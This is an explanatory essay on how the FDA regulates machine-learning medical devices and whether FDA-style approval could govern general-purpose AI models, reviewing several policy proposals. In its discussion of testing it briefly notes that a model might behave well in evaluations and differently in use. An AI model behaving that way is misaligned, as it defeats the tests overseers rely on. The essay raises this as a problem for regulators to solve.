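# Medical device machine learning practice as a template for governing general-purpose AI

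## How medical device regulators oversee machine learning

In American law a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease. That includes pacemakers, scalpels and a good deal of software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, keeps a public list of those that use artificial intelligence. In practice this mostly means machine learning, in which software's behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The list had just over 1,250 entries in July 2025, according to *FDA Oversight*, a brief for the Bipartisan Policy Center (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025). About three quarters of those were for radiology. By September 2026 the list had 1,614 entries, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026).

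Device regulators have years of experience with products that learn from data, change after sale, and work well or badly depending on who is using them. General-purpose AI models share those traits, which makes device regulation an appealing template for governing them. A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Device regulation starts from a statement of what the product is for, which developers of general-purpose models do not have to provide.

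### Intended use, and what follows from it

A product's intended use ("intended purpose" in EU law) is the purpose for which its maker offers it, as shown by the maker's claims, labelling and conduct. A disclaimer does not settle what that purpose is. Under the US federal rule, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, FDA looks for the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. It can find that intent in advertising, in what company representatives tell customers, in the product's design or in the way the product reaches buyers. A company does not intend another use merely because it knows doctors are using its authorized device that way. This exception does not cover a product that FDA has neither authorized nor exempted from review, which matters for chatbots that people consult about their health.

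The same code can fall inside or outside FDA oversight, depending on how it is used. Sandalow and colleagues give the example of a tool that transcribes clinical notes, which FDA would probably not regulate unless it started suggesting diagnoses.

ContaCT, software from Viz.ai that FDA authorized in February 2018, clearly shows how much depends on the declaration. It looks for large vessel occlusions, which are blockages in the brain's big arteries and a common cause of stroke. When a hospital takes a CT angiogram (a scan that uses dye to show the blood vessels), the software receives a copy, traces the large vessels and measures how far the dye-filled segments extend. If the length is below a fixed threshold of 60 millimetres, the software sends an alert to a stroke specialist's phone. A radiologist reads the same scan in the usual way, whether or not the software sends an alert.

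Viz.ai declared only one use for its software, which was to notify a specialist. FDA's decision summary, available online as Innolitics' *DEN170073 · Viz.Al, Inc. · QAS · Feb 13, 2018 · Radiology*, shows that the reviewers assessed risk based on that use. If the software misses a blockage, no alert goes out and the radiologist finds the blockage at the normal time, so the patient is no worse off than without the software. If it raises a false alarm, a specialist loses a few minutes looking at a scan. The reviewers concluded that there were no major risks because the device runs alongside ordinary care, and they put it in the middle of FDA's three risk classes. If Viz.ai had offered the same algorithm to rule out strokes, this reasoning would not have held, because a miss could have delayed a stroke patient's treatment.

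The declared use also limited the patients to people over 22 who had gone through a hospital's stroke assessment and had a head and neck angiogram. Viz.ai tested the software on 300 scans of such patients from two American sites, about half of them with a blockage. The company could exclude scans with metal artifacts, missing slices or slices thicker than 0.625 millimetres.

A new product also needs a comparator, which it has to match or beat. A diagnostic tool would naturally be compared with a doctor's diagnosis, but ContaCT, a notification tool, was compared with the time a radiologist takes to read the scan and call the specialist. Viz.ai could make that comparison in only 44 cases, those where the blockage was real, the software had caught it and the hospital had recorded when the call took place. The average wait was 58.7 minutes under ordinary care and 7.3 minutes with ContaCT, and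 the software was faster in 42 of the 44 cases. The sample favors the software because it leaves out every blockage the software missed. FDA's reviewers acknowledged a possible bias but judged the gap too large for it to matter.

Measured against neuroradiologists' readings, ContaCT had a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%, so it missed about one blockage in eight and raised a false alarm on about one clear scan in ten. FDA redacted the targets that Viz.ai had to reach but recorded that the results exceeded them. Missing one blockage in eight is tolerable in an early warning that supplements normal care, though it would be alarming in a tool that made the final diagnosis. The false alarms are also tolerable, although they would look worse outside the test. If only one scan in ten showed a blockage, those error rates would make about half of all alerts false.

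The labelling repeats the same limits. It restricts the phone app to stroke specialists and people with similar training, warns them not to diagnose from the compressed images on the phone, and tells them to review the full images before deciding on care. The declared use also allowed Viz.ai to skip a study of how well doctors read scans with the software's help, on the grounds that the software gives no diagnostic output for them to rely on.

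In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, FDA warned that some users of this type of software might not know what it was for. It reminded them that a scan without an alert may still show a blockage, that some products do not check every vessel, and that using the software for anything other than its intended use could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. Nothing in the letter suggests that the algorithms had become less accurate. But a doctor who assumes that no alert means no blockage removes the safeguard on which FDA's risk assessment relied. The declared use is binding on the company but closer to advice for the doctor.

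### Three risk classes and three routes to market

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors, for which general rules on labelling and manufacturing are enough. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including many AI devices, and adds "special controls", which are requirements FDA writes for a specific type of device. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do serious harm.

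FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020) explains that any device not on the market before 28 May 1976 automatically starts in class III, regardless of its risk, and stays there until FDA moves it. Makers of moderate-risk software therefore need to get it moved to a lower class, which they can do in two ways.

Most machine learning devices go through FDA's 510(k) process, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, but its technology can differ if the differences raise no new kind of safety question and the maker can show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. This often requires no clinical trial. Sandalow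 and colleagues call it the fastest and least burdensome route. They caution that clearance means FDA has found the device comparable to its predicate, not that it has endorsed the device's clinical benefit.

A low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate can reach the market through De Novo classification. Viz.ai applied for this classification for ContaCT at the end of September 2017, and FDA granted it four and a half months later. The decision also created a new category, radiological triage and notification software, with special controls. Every company in the category must describe its algorithm in detail, test it under protocols fixed beforehand, include enough cases from important patient subgroups, and tell users about the situations in which it may fail. When FDA announced the decision, it noted that later triage software with the same intended use could go through 510(k).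 Viz.ai's next product, Viz ICH, which flags bleeding in the brain, did so under the same regulation in 79 days, according to the dates in FDA's clearance record.

Devices that stay in class III need premarket approval, for which the maker cannot rely on a predicate and must prove safety and effectiveness with its own robust clinical evidence. Few AI devices have taken this route so far. A device type's class can change. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that FDA had moved medical image analyzers, software that helps radiologists detect abnormalities, from class III to class II.

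The radiology software company Harrison.ai asked, roughly, for lighter review of later products from companies that had already been through this process. Its petition would have exempted four types of radiology AI, including triage software, from 510(k) under certain conditions, and let makers assess the risk of their own devices. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would let entirely new products, with new architectures and data sources, into clinics without FDA review.

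FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency argued that a clearance for one task is weak evidence about the next, because the expertise, the data and the method for establishing the right answer all change with the task. Software that detects a possible lesion needs different tests from software that scores how suspicious the lesion looks. FDA also noted that over several years it had put every application under one product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or its results, although many of the applicants had won authorization for similar software before. FDA was defending its own role, and a hold can be over a fixable problem, but the holds are still evidence against licensing AI developers instead of reviewing their products one by one.

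### Devices are not drugs

The FDA's requirements for medical devices are much lighter than its requirements for drugs, which many people who call for an "FDA for AI" seem to have in mind. A company with a new drug generally has to run controlled trials in people and produce substantial evidence that the drug works. Resemblance to an older drug helps little. The main exception is a generic, which contains the same active ingredient and can rely on the original's trials. For devices, the standard is a "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", and a 510(k) application is based on showing that the new device is similar to one already legally on the market.

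ContaCT illustrates the gap between evidence for devices and evidence for drugs. Viz.ai tested the software on old scans, so no patient's treatment depended on the result, and the study did not measure whether patients recovered better. FDA reasoned that patients should gain because the software saves time before a specialist steps in, and published research equates each minute saved before treatment with about four extra days of healthy life. That reasoning is sensible, but drug reviewers would normally want a test of whether patients actually gain, though they too sometimes accept stand-in measures.

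Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for each AI device that FDA had authorized by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had a link to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Some devices, such as software that sharpens an image, hardly need a mortality trial, and the search will have missed unregistered work. But Lunde puts part of the blame on the predicate system, along with poor financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials across many hospitals. A company has little reason to pay for a trial if it can reach the market by showing that its device resembles an existing one.

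A practical argument for the lighter approach is that software changes often, so a five-year trial could end after the product it tested is no longer sold. A drug, by contrast, remains the same molecule for decades. Frontier models are replaced even faster than medical device software.

Drug and device regulation both rely on intended use. FDA revised its definitions of the term for drugs and devices together in 2021, and the law firm King & Spalding found the changes almost identical. Copying drug regulation would therefore not solve the problem that general-purpose AI lacks an intended use. Drug rules would require more evidence for each use without specifying what the uses are.

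### Oversight after authorization, and the human-AI team

Medical AI can also become less accurate after release, for example when the mix of patients shifts or a hospital changes its equipment. Regulators have responded with the lifecycle approach, which treats design, testing, release, updates and monitoring as one continuous duty. Premarket review, the examination of evidence before sale, is only one stage of it. Regulators from different countries align their methods through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) divides a device's life into eight steps, from planning to "sunsetting", the product's retirement.

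American practice lags behind the theory. FDA's powers of postmarket monitoring (collecting and acting on evidence about a product in use) are weaker than its powers before sale. The agency depends heavily on reports of malfunctions and injuries, which Sandalow and colleagues describe as incomplete, uneven in quality and poor at capturing problems specific to AI. A device may slowly lose accuracy without causing an incident that anyone thinks to report. According to 康 (2026), in *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*, FDA has begun to address this by hiring the nonprofit ECRI to gather 12 months of performance data from participating hospitals, test selected devices in its own laboratory and publish the results on a public website.

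FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) condensed their general approach into ten short principles, which MHRA published in Britain as *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021). An international version, IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), followed in January 2025. Neither version is law. Three of their ideas are the most promising for governing general-purpose AI. The first is lifecycle oversight, which includes monitoring models in real use. The second is planned change, meaning that makers should control the risks of retraining a model and tell users about updates. FDA has built on this with change control plans. It authorizes a plan along with the device, and the maker can then carry out the changes specified in the plan without a new application. The third is the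 human-AI team. Regulators want to know how well people perform with the software in the setting where they will use it, because a tool that is accurate on its own can still lead doctors to make mistakes if they trust it too much or ignore it.

In the 2021 version, the first principle asked makers to draw on several disciplines throughout a product's life. The 2025 version puts a good understanding of the device's intended use ahead of this. IMDRF argues in the introduction that a clear statement of intended use is more important with generative AI, which produces text or images and can serve many purposes.

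### A model with no declared use

For a device that contains a general-purpose model, that answer may work. A company can take a foundation model, offer it as a tool for drafting chest X-ray reports and submit evidence for that one use. But the company does not control the underlying model, and IMDRF lists loss of performance after changes to a third party's general-purpose model among the risks that device makers should manage. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that FDA had yet to authorize any device that uses generative AI, although it had granted a handful "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a 2025 article in JAMA, called for special mechanisms to evaluate large language models.

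The general-purpose model itself would be harder to put through the review that ContaCT received. Its users include students, programmers and people with chest pain, so there is no patient population to sample from. The right comparator for a legal question would be useless for a chemistry question, and a one-in-eight error rate might be fine for restaurant tips but disastrous for drug doses. No label could cover all of these uses. FDA's reviewers would struggle even to choose a risk class, since they chose ContaCT's by asking what happens to a particular patient when the software is wrong.

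The three ideas that could carry over to general-purpose AI depend on intended use to different degrees. Without declaring a purpose, a developer can look for harm after release, check whether an update has made a model worse at something, and run experiments on people working with the model. But someone still has to decide what counts as harm, worse performance, or good work. For a medical device, the intended use already sets those standards. It remains an open question which of these methods still work when nobody has declared a use, and what could replace it as the standard.

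## Proposals to regulate foundation models as the FDA regulates medical products

Calls for an "FDA for AI" predate ChatGPT. The lawyer Andrew Tutt published *An FDA for Algorithms* in 2017, and the idea became popular in 2023. That May, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a Senate hearing that the first priority should be an FDA-like safety review before AI products are widely used. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) counted 43 submissions to a US government consultation on AI accountability that mentioned the FDA as an inspiration. Few proponents explained what an FDA-style regulator would do with a model that has no declared use.

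*Safe before sale*, a discussion paper by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, tried to supply the missing detail. The institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, reviewed the literature for the paper and interviewed 20 experts from industry, universities, think tanks and government. It acknowledges that the sample is small and that many interviewees may already have strongly favored an FDA model.

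### The comparison with high-risk devices

The paper compares foundation models with class III devices, the FDA's highest-risk class, and concludes that the models are at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous. They may also do wider damage, because a fault in a foundation model can reach every hospital, school and bank whose software runs on it, while a faulty device harms the patients who use it.

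Regulators broadly understand how medical devices cause harm, and the harm starts when the product reaches patients, a step the FDA can block. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that this is why premarket review can work even for medical software with a wide range of purposes. For foundation models, however, nobody has agreed on where the risks arise or where they spread beyond control. The paper cites reports that people had used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write code for phishing, which tricks people into giving up personal data. The ability might have arisen in training, when the model learned to program, or after release, when it accepted the requests. It might have spread through ChatGPT, through other companies' products or through a leak. A regulator would need to know where the ability arose and how it spread before deciding where to put a checkpoint.

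The choice of class III makes the FDA look stricter than it usually is with software. To show how review works, the paper gives the hypothetical example of a program that guides a robotic arm to a vein to draw blood. Its maker tests it on 50 patients at each of 15 sites, aiming for 98% accuracy. After approval, the FDA checks a 1% sample of patient data every six months. But only about 2% of medical software is in class III, according to a footnote in the paper. Most AI devices, including the stroke software ContaCT, reach hospitals without such a trial. A regulator that copied the FDA's usual treatment of AI would demand much less evidence than the paper proposes.

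### Weaknesses in the FDA's own record

The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that the FDA judges a product only against its maker's claims. The company therefore chooses the standard for review when it defines the product's intended use. If a company claims good accuracy on average, or offers its product only to people over 60, the FDA does not push it to serve anyone else. The agency also does little about harms that come from wider inequalities. The Institute's paper cites healthcare algorithms that systematically misjudged Black patients' needs because they relied on past spending, which did not reflect how much care those patients required.

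Another weakness is that a multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favors large companies. The paper suggests copying the European Medicines Agency's office for smaller firms, which helps them through the regulatory process for reduced fees. Those firms' success rate rose from 40% in 2016 to 89% in 2020. The paper partly credits the office, though a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the rise it caused.

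The FDA also depends on industry for expertise. The consulting firm McKinsey advised it on opioid policy while drug companies were paying McKinsey to help them sell opioids. This problem would probably be worse in AI, because the companies that build frontier models hold much of the knowledge about them. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a well-funded regulator that can hire its own experts, funded partly by compulsory fees on developers. Such fees covered about half of the FDA's budget of roughly $8 billion in 2023.

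The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) warns that companies that pay fees to the FDA gain leverage over it, because the agency must regularly submit its budget to them. A general levy set by the legislature would avoid most of that problem, since the regulator would not have to submit its budget to the companies that pay.

### Separate checks on the model and its uses

*Safe before sale* makes 16 recommendations. Most apply to a particular layer of the AI supply chain, which runs from chips and training data through the foundation model to the products that companies build on it. The table lists the main recommendations.

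| Layer | What the paper recommends | FDA practice it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Data and computing power | Developers notify the regulator before large training runs and document their models and data. Regulators track AI chips. | Early consultation with device makers, unique device identifiers, quality management systems |
| Foundation model | Developers pass a premarket review that includes outside audits and perhaps a small-scale trial. They also list planned changes, make the model's outputs detectable and take complaints about serious risks. | Clinical trials, third-party evidence, change control plans, incident reporting programmes |
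| Application | Existing regulators approve uses according to risk. Companies tell people which model a product runs on. | Rules for off-the-shelf software and for software of unknown origin |
| After release | Companies report incidents and near misses, and withdraw harmful models. An ombudsman hears complaints. Regulators can inspect developers. | Adverse event reports, recalls, inspection powers |

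Because foundation models lack an intended use, the paper splits their review in two. Just before release, the model's regulator reviews dangers that could appear in any setting. Dangers that depend on the setting are left to the regulator already responsible for that setting. The FDA treats off-the-shelf software similarly, requiring further approval before a component goes into a high-risk device unless the agency has already approved it for that context. A company that wanted to use an approved foundation model to run part of a power grid would still need the energy regulator's permission, but would have less to prove.

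The second check is easier to design because the model has a declared use by then. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that no accepted benchmarks exist for the first. It suggests starting with transparency requirements and exploratory evidence, such as a release to a limited group of vetted researchers, and setting pass marks as the science improves. Until then, the regulator could demand extensive information but would have no fixed standard for refusing approval, whereas Viz.ai had performance targets to reach.

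The paper also leaves open which models should face the strictest review. It suggests considering traits visible before release, such as how general a model is, and traits that emerge later, such as how many people and products use it. It does not settle whether anyone can recall a foundation model. A developer can switch off access to a model that runs only on its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior, a recall order cannot retrieve the copies.

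### Evidence that a product works

The AI Now Institute, an American research organization that studies the power of the technology industry, based its report on a meeting of former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists, journalists and academics. The institute looked mainly at drugs and took no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. One of its main criticisms is that AI policy concentrates on safety and neglects efficacy, which is whether a product does what it is supposed to do.

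The FDA has to decide whether a drug's benefits justify its side effects, and a regulator that measures only harm cannot make that judgment. The AI Now Institute raises this objection to red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Red teaming can expose dangers, but it does not show that the product is useful, and companies usually choose the methods and measures themselves.

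An efficacy test needs an endpoint, an outcome that the regulator and the company agree to measure. For a cancer drug, it might be survival or tumor size. The report acknowledges that makers of general-purpose systems are much less likely to make claims specific enough to test. But they do advertise, and it notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can ask companies to support their claims about AI products' capabilities. If a developer advertises its model as good at programming or answering health questions, a regulator could require evidence for that claim. This would cover only the uses the developer chose to promote, and developers might respond by making their advertising vaguer.

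It also matters whom the product works for. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the organization that uses an AI system from the people it uses the system on. Software that screens job applicants may save an employer time while wrongly rejecting good candidates. An efficacy test that asked only the employer would miss those rejections.

The report's other main argument is that the FDA has made companies produce knowledge. It draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who advised the project and argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Congress created that incentive in stages. A 1906 act dealt mainly with labels. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to submit proof of safety before selling a new drug. It began requiring proof of efficacy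 in 1962, and in 2007 it required the FDA to publish the analysis behind its approvals. A company that cannot sell without evidence will pay for the research, and other scientists can build on whatever becomes public.

This argument is persuasive, but the history of medical devices suggests a limit. Companies study what the regulator requires them to study, and for most AI devices that has not included whether patients do better. If a premarket review of foundation models required only benchmark scores, the public might still not learn what the models do in use.

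The AI Now Institute thinks FDA methods fit best at the application layer. It calls the problems at the foundation model layer "potentially intractable", because nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. For that layer, it suggests looking to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. At a minimum, it asks that developers be required to document their models and training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that by the time a model reaches applications, its risks may already have spread.

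Whether to regulate foundation models or their applications depends on the danger. A health regulator can test a product that might recommend the wrong drug dose. But when a user asks a general chatbot for help making a pathogen, there may be no specialized product to test, so a check on applications would come too late or not at all.

### A licence to train

*Certified Safe* (2024) would start the checks earlier than either of these reports would. It describes how an imaginary Federal AI Administration could license frontier models in five phases, each with a gate that the developer must pass. It draws mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new type of aircraft, with some elements of FDA drug approval.

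In the first phase, ideation, the developer discusses its plans with the regulator and reports how much computing power it intends to use for training. Normally, only projects above 10²⁶ operations continue to the later phases of review, though the regulator can also require review of a smaller project with an unusual design. The threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

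In the second phase, before training, a board of outside experts and government officials reviews the developer's application. The developer must fully describe the model and its training data, and say where it plans to release the model. It must also provide a training timetable and forecast the model's performance at several checkpoints (saved intermediate versions). Finally, it must show that its safety measures would be adequate for a model somewhat more capable than forecast, and that its data centers are secure against theft. If the board is satisfied, the regulator grants a training authorization.

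The developer has a reason to forecast honestly. If it predicts too much capability, it has to pay for safeguards it does not need, and if it predicts too little, the regulator may pause the training. But the forecasts rest on scaling laws, which are formulas that estimate a model's general performance from the computing power and data used to train it. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that this method may miss a specific ability that appears suddenly, which is the kind of ability a safety regulator would most want to know about.

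In the third phase, training, the regulator monitors the work and draws up a "certification basis" with the developer, listing every requirement the finished model must meet before release. The developer plans an experiment for each requirement. In the fourth phase, compliance showing and finding, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator verifies the results. A model that passes receives a deployment card stating the conditions of its release, along with instructions for continued safety. The developer has to follow these throughout the final phase, after deployment, and the regulator should be able to order a recall.

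The certification basis, a complete list of what a safe model must and must not do, replaces the intended use. With that list, the regulator does not need to know what the model is for. *Certified Safe* counts writing the list among its five major challenges, together with inventing reliable experiments for each requirement. The proposal is therefore most detailed about the procedure and leaves the content of the safety standard for later research.

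Another problem is that a fixed computing threshold would miss models that become dangerous below it, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power. *Certified Safe* itself notes that Gopher, the best language model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters (weights), and that a model with only 7 billion outperformed it by late 2023. Lowering the threshold over time would help, but the regulator would then have to review more developers and more models.

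### Where frontier AI fits poorly

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined whether this kind of regulation could work for frontier models. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote a history of the FDA's power over drugs. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a company to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and decides from the results whether the company may take it.

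The definition requires both experiments and a regulator that can refuse permission, so it excludes laws that only make companies report their test results and licences that do not depend on experiments. This combination leads companies to test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers. It also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because their next product will need approval too. This second incentive should work well on frontier developers, which release new models often.

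*Certified Safe* and the Ada Lovelace Institute's check on foundation models both meet the definition. Compulsory documentation, the minimum the AI Now Institute would accept, does not meet it and so avoids many of the difficulties that follow.

Carpenter and Ezell begin with the difficulty of defining the product. A drug regulator approves a particular molecule, but other people can alter an AI model after its release, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or connecting it to other software. It is hard to say when the result counts as a new product, or whether regulators can learn anything about one version from an incident with another. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require extra checks after a "substantial modification", but someone still has to define the term. *Certified Safe* counts the operations that go into training and fine-tuning, which are easy to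 measure. But capabilities can also improve without any training. The paper's own footnotes mention chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning and immediately improved every sufficiently capable model.

A frontier model can also be dangerous before its release, because a thief who copies its weights has the whole model. Few people would want to steal a drug that failed its trials. A regime that waits until release does not address the risk of theft before then. *Certified Safe* addresses it best, by requiring secure data centers before training starts. The Ada Lovelace Institute would at least require developers to notify the regulator of large training runs.

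Carpenter and Ezell note that today's frontier developers are few and well known, but that falling costs could bring in many smaller ones. They add that companies that build products on other people's models also make decisions that affect safety, often without the access or expertise to test the model properly. In medicine, doctors decide who gets a product and courts can make its maker pay for injuries, but AI has few equivalents so far. The second check in the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal covers companies that build on other people's models, and the proposal calls for developers to share information with them. *Certified Safe* proposes regulating only the model, not the products that companies build on it.

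The deepest problem is designing tests that can show whether a model is safe. Drug regulators know that many drugs can damage the liver, how to detect the damage and how to estimate its probability from trials. For frontier AI, nobody can estimate the probability of some known dangers, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Red teams tend to look for problems that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well in tests and differently in use. None of the three proposals solves these problems. The Ada Lovelace Institute hopes that early reviews will teach regulators what to look for, *Certified Safe* leaves the list of requirements to be written, and the AI Now Institute doubts that FDA-style testing can work for foundation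 models.

Even a good test is useless if the company does not run it or hides the result. The FDA has trouble getting companies to finish studies after approval. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 promised follow-up studies five years later. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners and that nothing similar exists for AI. Both *Certified Safe* and the Ada Lovelace Institute recommend whistleblower protection and a regulator with broad access to information. These measures would help, but they require a large, expert staff.

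The regulator has to find out that a model exists. Large training runs need so much computing power that cloud companies or governments could probably detect them. *Certified Safe* raises the possibility that a company could train a model legally and then use it internally without permission, which would be harder to detect. Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules. A dangerous drug mainly harms the people who take it, but a model released in one country can cause harm in others, so national approval offers less protection.

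Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk the two greatest obstacles, but they do not claim that approval regulation is impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and the federal government could inspect and remove drugs decades before it could veto them. Regulators could learn what to measure from lighter rules for AI, such as reporting requirements. Carpenter and Ezell also do not think that differences between countries must lead to ever weaker standards, since European drug regulation moved toward the stricter American approach. They do worry that gradual learning works only if the early mistakes are survivable.

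### Which objections also apply to device rules

Carpenter and Ezell wrote mainly about drugs and class III devices, so some of their objections are weaker under the lighter rules that govern most medical AI. One is the need for large samples: a drug company may have to recruit thousands of patients, but Viz.ai needed only a few hundred old scans. A regulator that reviewed AI models in this way could use much smaller tests. Compliance would also cost less, which weakens the argument that only the largest companies could afford approval.

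Product changes are also less of a problem under device rules, since change control plans already allow some software updates. But these plans only cover changes that the maker controls, not fine-tuning by someone who downloads the model.

The other objections apply to device-style regulation as well as drug-style regulation. Device reviewers, like drug reviewers, need to know what harm they are looking for. The FDA could accept a small study of ContaCT because it knew what a missed blockage would mean for a patient in ordinary care. Theft before release, secret development, foreign competitors and careless companies downstream would also be problems for a device-style regulator. Device rules might even make the central problem worse, because they accept less evidence when a product has a clear intended use, which a general-purpose model lacks.

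Under the FDA's 510(k) pathway, a device is compared with an older one, called its predicate, which may itself have reached the market by the same kind of comparison. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites reviews that found "predicate creep", in which devices drift over several generations from the use that the FDA originally approved. Approval of new drugs mostly avoids this weakness.

### Five generations of equivalent models

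If a regulator cleared each AI model by comparing it only with its predecessor, small permitted increases in harmful answers could add up. Suppose, hypothetically, that the regulator fully reviews one model and finds that it gives harmful answers to 2% of test questions. It then accepts each later model as equivalent if the harmful answer rate is no more than 20% higher than the predecessor's. If every model uses the whole allowance, the rate after *n* generations is 2% × 1.2ⁿ, which reaches 5.0% in the fifth. The regulator would have found every model equivalent to the one before it, but the fifth successor would give harmful answers about two and a half times as often as the model that was fully reviewed.

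The regulator might not notice that it was making this allowance. If each test has 1,000 questions, the difference between any two neighboring models is smaller than one standard error, the typical random error in measuring that difference. A rule against statistically significant increases would therefore usually allow each step. Comparing the original model directly with the fifth would very probably reveal the change, because the gap of three percentage points is more than three times the standard error.

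Risk also depends on how much harm each bad answer does. Suppose the harmful answer rate grows by 20% per generation, and the average harm from a bad answer grows by 30% because people rely on each new model for more serious matters. After five generations, the expected harm per question is (1.2 × 1.3)⁵, or about nine times the original level. For medical devices, the requirement that a new product have the same intended use as its predicate slows the growth in harm per error, though predicate creep shows that it does not stop it. A general-purpose model has no declared use to impose a similar limit. Over a few versions, a chatbot that answers questions could become an agent that spends money and runs code, without any single version looking very different from the last.

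These figures are a worst case under the assumptions, since developers also make models safer and a new version may have a lower error rate than the old one. But improvements could also make frontier models riskier. A better stroke detector is safer for patients, whereas a model that is better at biology may be more useful to someone who wants to make a weapon. An equivalence test that treated higher scores as a good sign would approve the biology model. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility that a new foundation model very similar to an existing one might not count as a new system, in which case it would not face an equivalence test.

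Aviation, the main inspiration for *Certified Safe*, has had a disaster of this kind. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX as a variant of an aircraft type it had first approved in 1967. The plane's new flight control system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites the aircraft as a case of underreporting changes to avoid costs such as retraining pilots. *Certified Safe* justifies its choice of aviation by noting that only two people had died on American commercial flights since 2010, but that figure excludes both crashes because they happened abroad.

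A regulator could limit the drift by comparing every new model with the original as well as with its predecessor. In the example, a total allowance of 20% would stop the second successor, at 2.9%. The comparison with the original would become less useful over time, because the original test would not cover abilities the first model lacked. The regulator would need to keep adding tests for those abilities and set absolute limits on the results, since no earlier model could serve as a predicate for them.

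## Approving changes in advance, tested on a chatbot update

A company that retrains its stroke detector on new scans has changed the device. If the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, FDA generally requires a new application before the company can release it. This is a heavy burden for a company that may want to retrain its software several times a year. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, an article on European device law, notes that manufacturers often avoid the cost of reassessment by selling a model that never changes. Such a model cannot adapt when its accuracy starts to fall.

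Under a change control plan, FDA authorizes later changes to a device along with the device itself. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The statute took effect on 29 December of that year. FDA finalized its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

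Other regulators are moving in the same direction. IMDRF has finalized a document on how regulators can adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The EU AI Act exempts changes that a provider defined at the first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

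### What goes into a plan

A plan has three parts, starting with a description of modifications. In the December 2024 guidance, FDA recommends that this description list a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. A maker might retrain the model to improve its measured performance, enable the device to accept images from another make of scanner, or adapt it to a subgroup of its existing patients. The description also covers how often updates will come, whether people or software will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

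The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out the changes, including where the new data will come from, how the maker will retrain and test the model, and how the update will reach users. The maker must set the pass marks in advance. It tests the changes separately and together, and compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If the new version fails because of the planned change, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. FDA also asks how the maker will monitor the device after the update and whether the maker has criteria for going back to an earlier version.

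In the impact assessment, the maker has to weigh the benefits and risks of each change, explain how one change might affect another, and describe their cumulative effect.

FDA expects makers to follow the plan closely. In one of its hypothetical examples, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to establish the right answers by a different method. The plan covered the change but not that way of testing it, so the company needs a new application. If a company departs from its plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can have it seized or seek an injunction.

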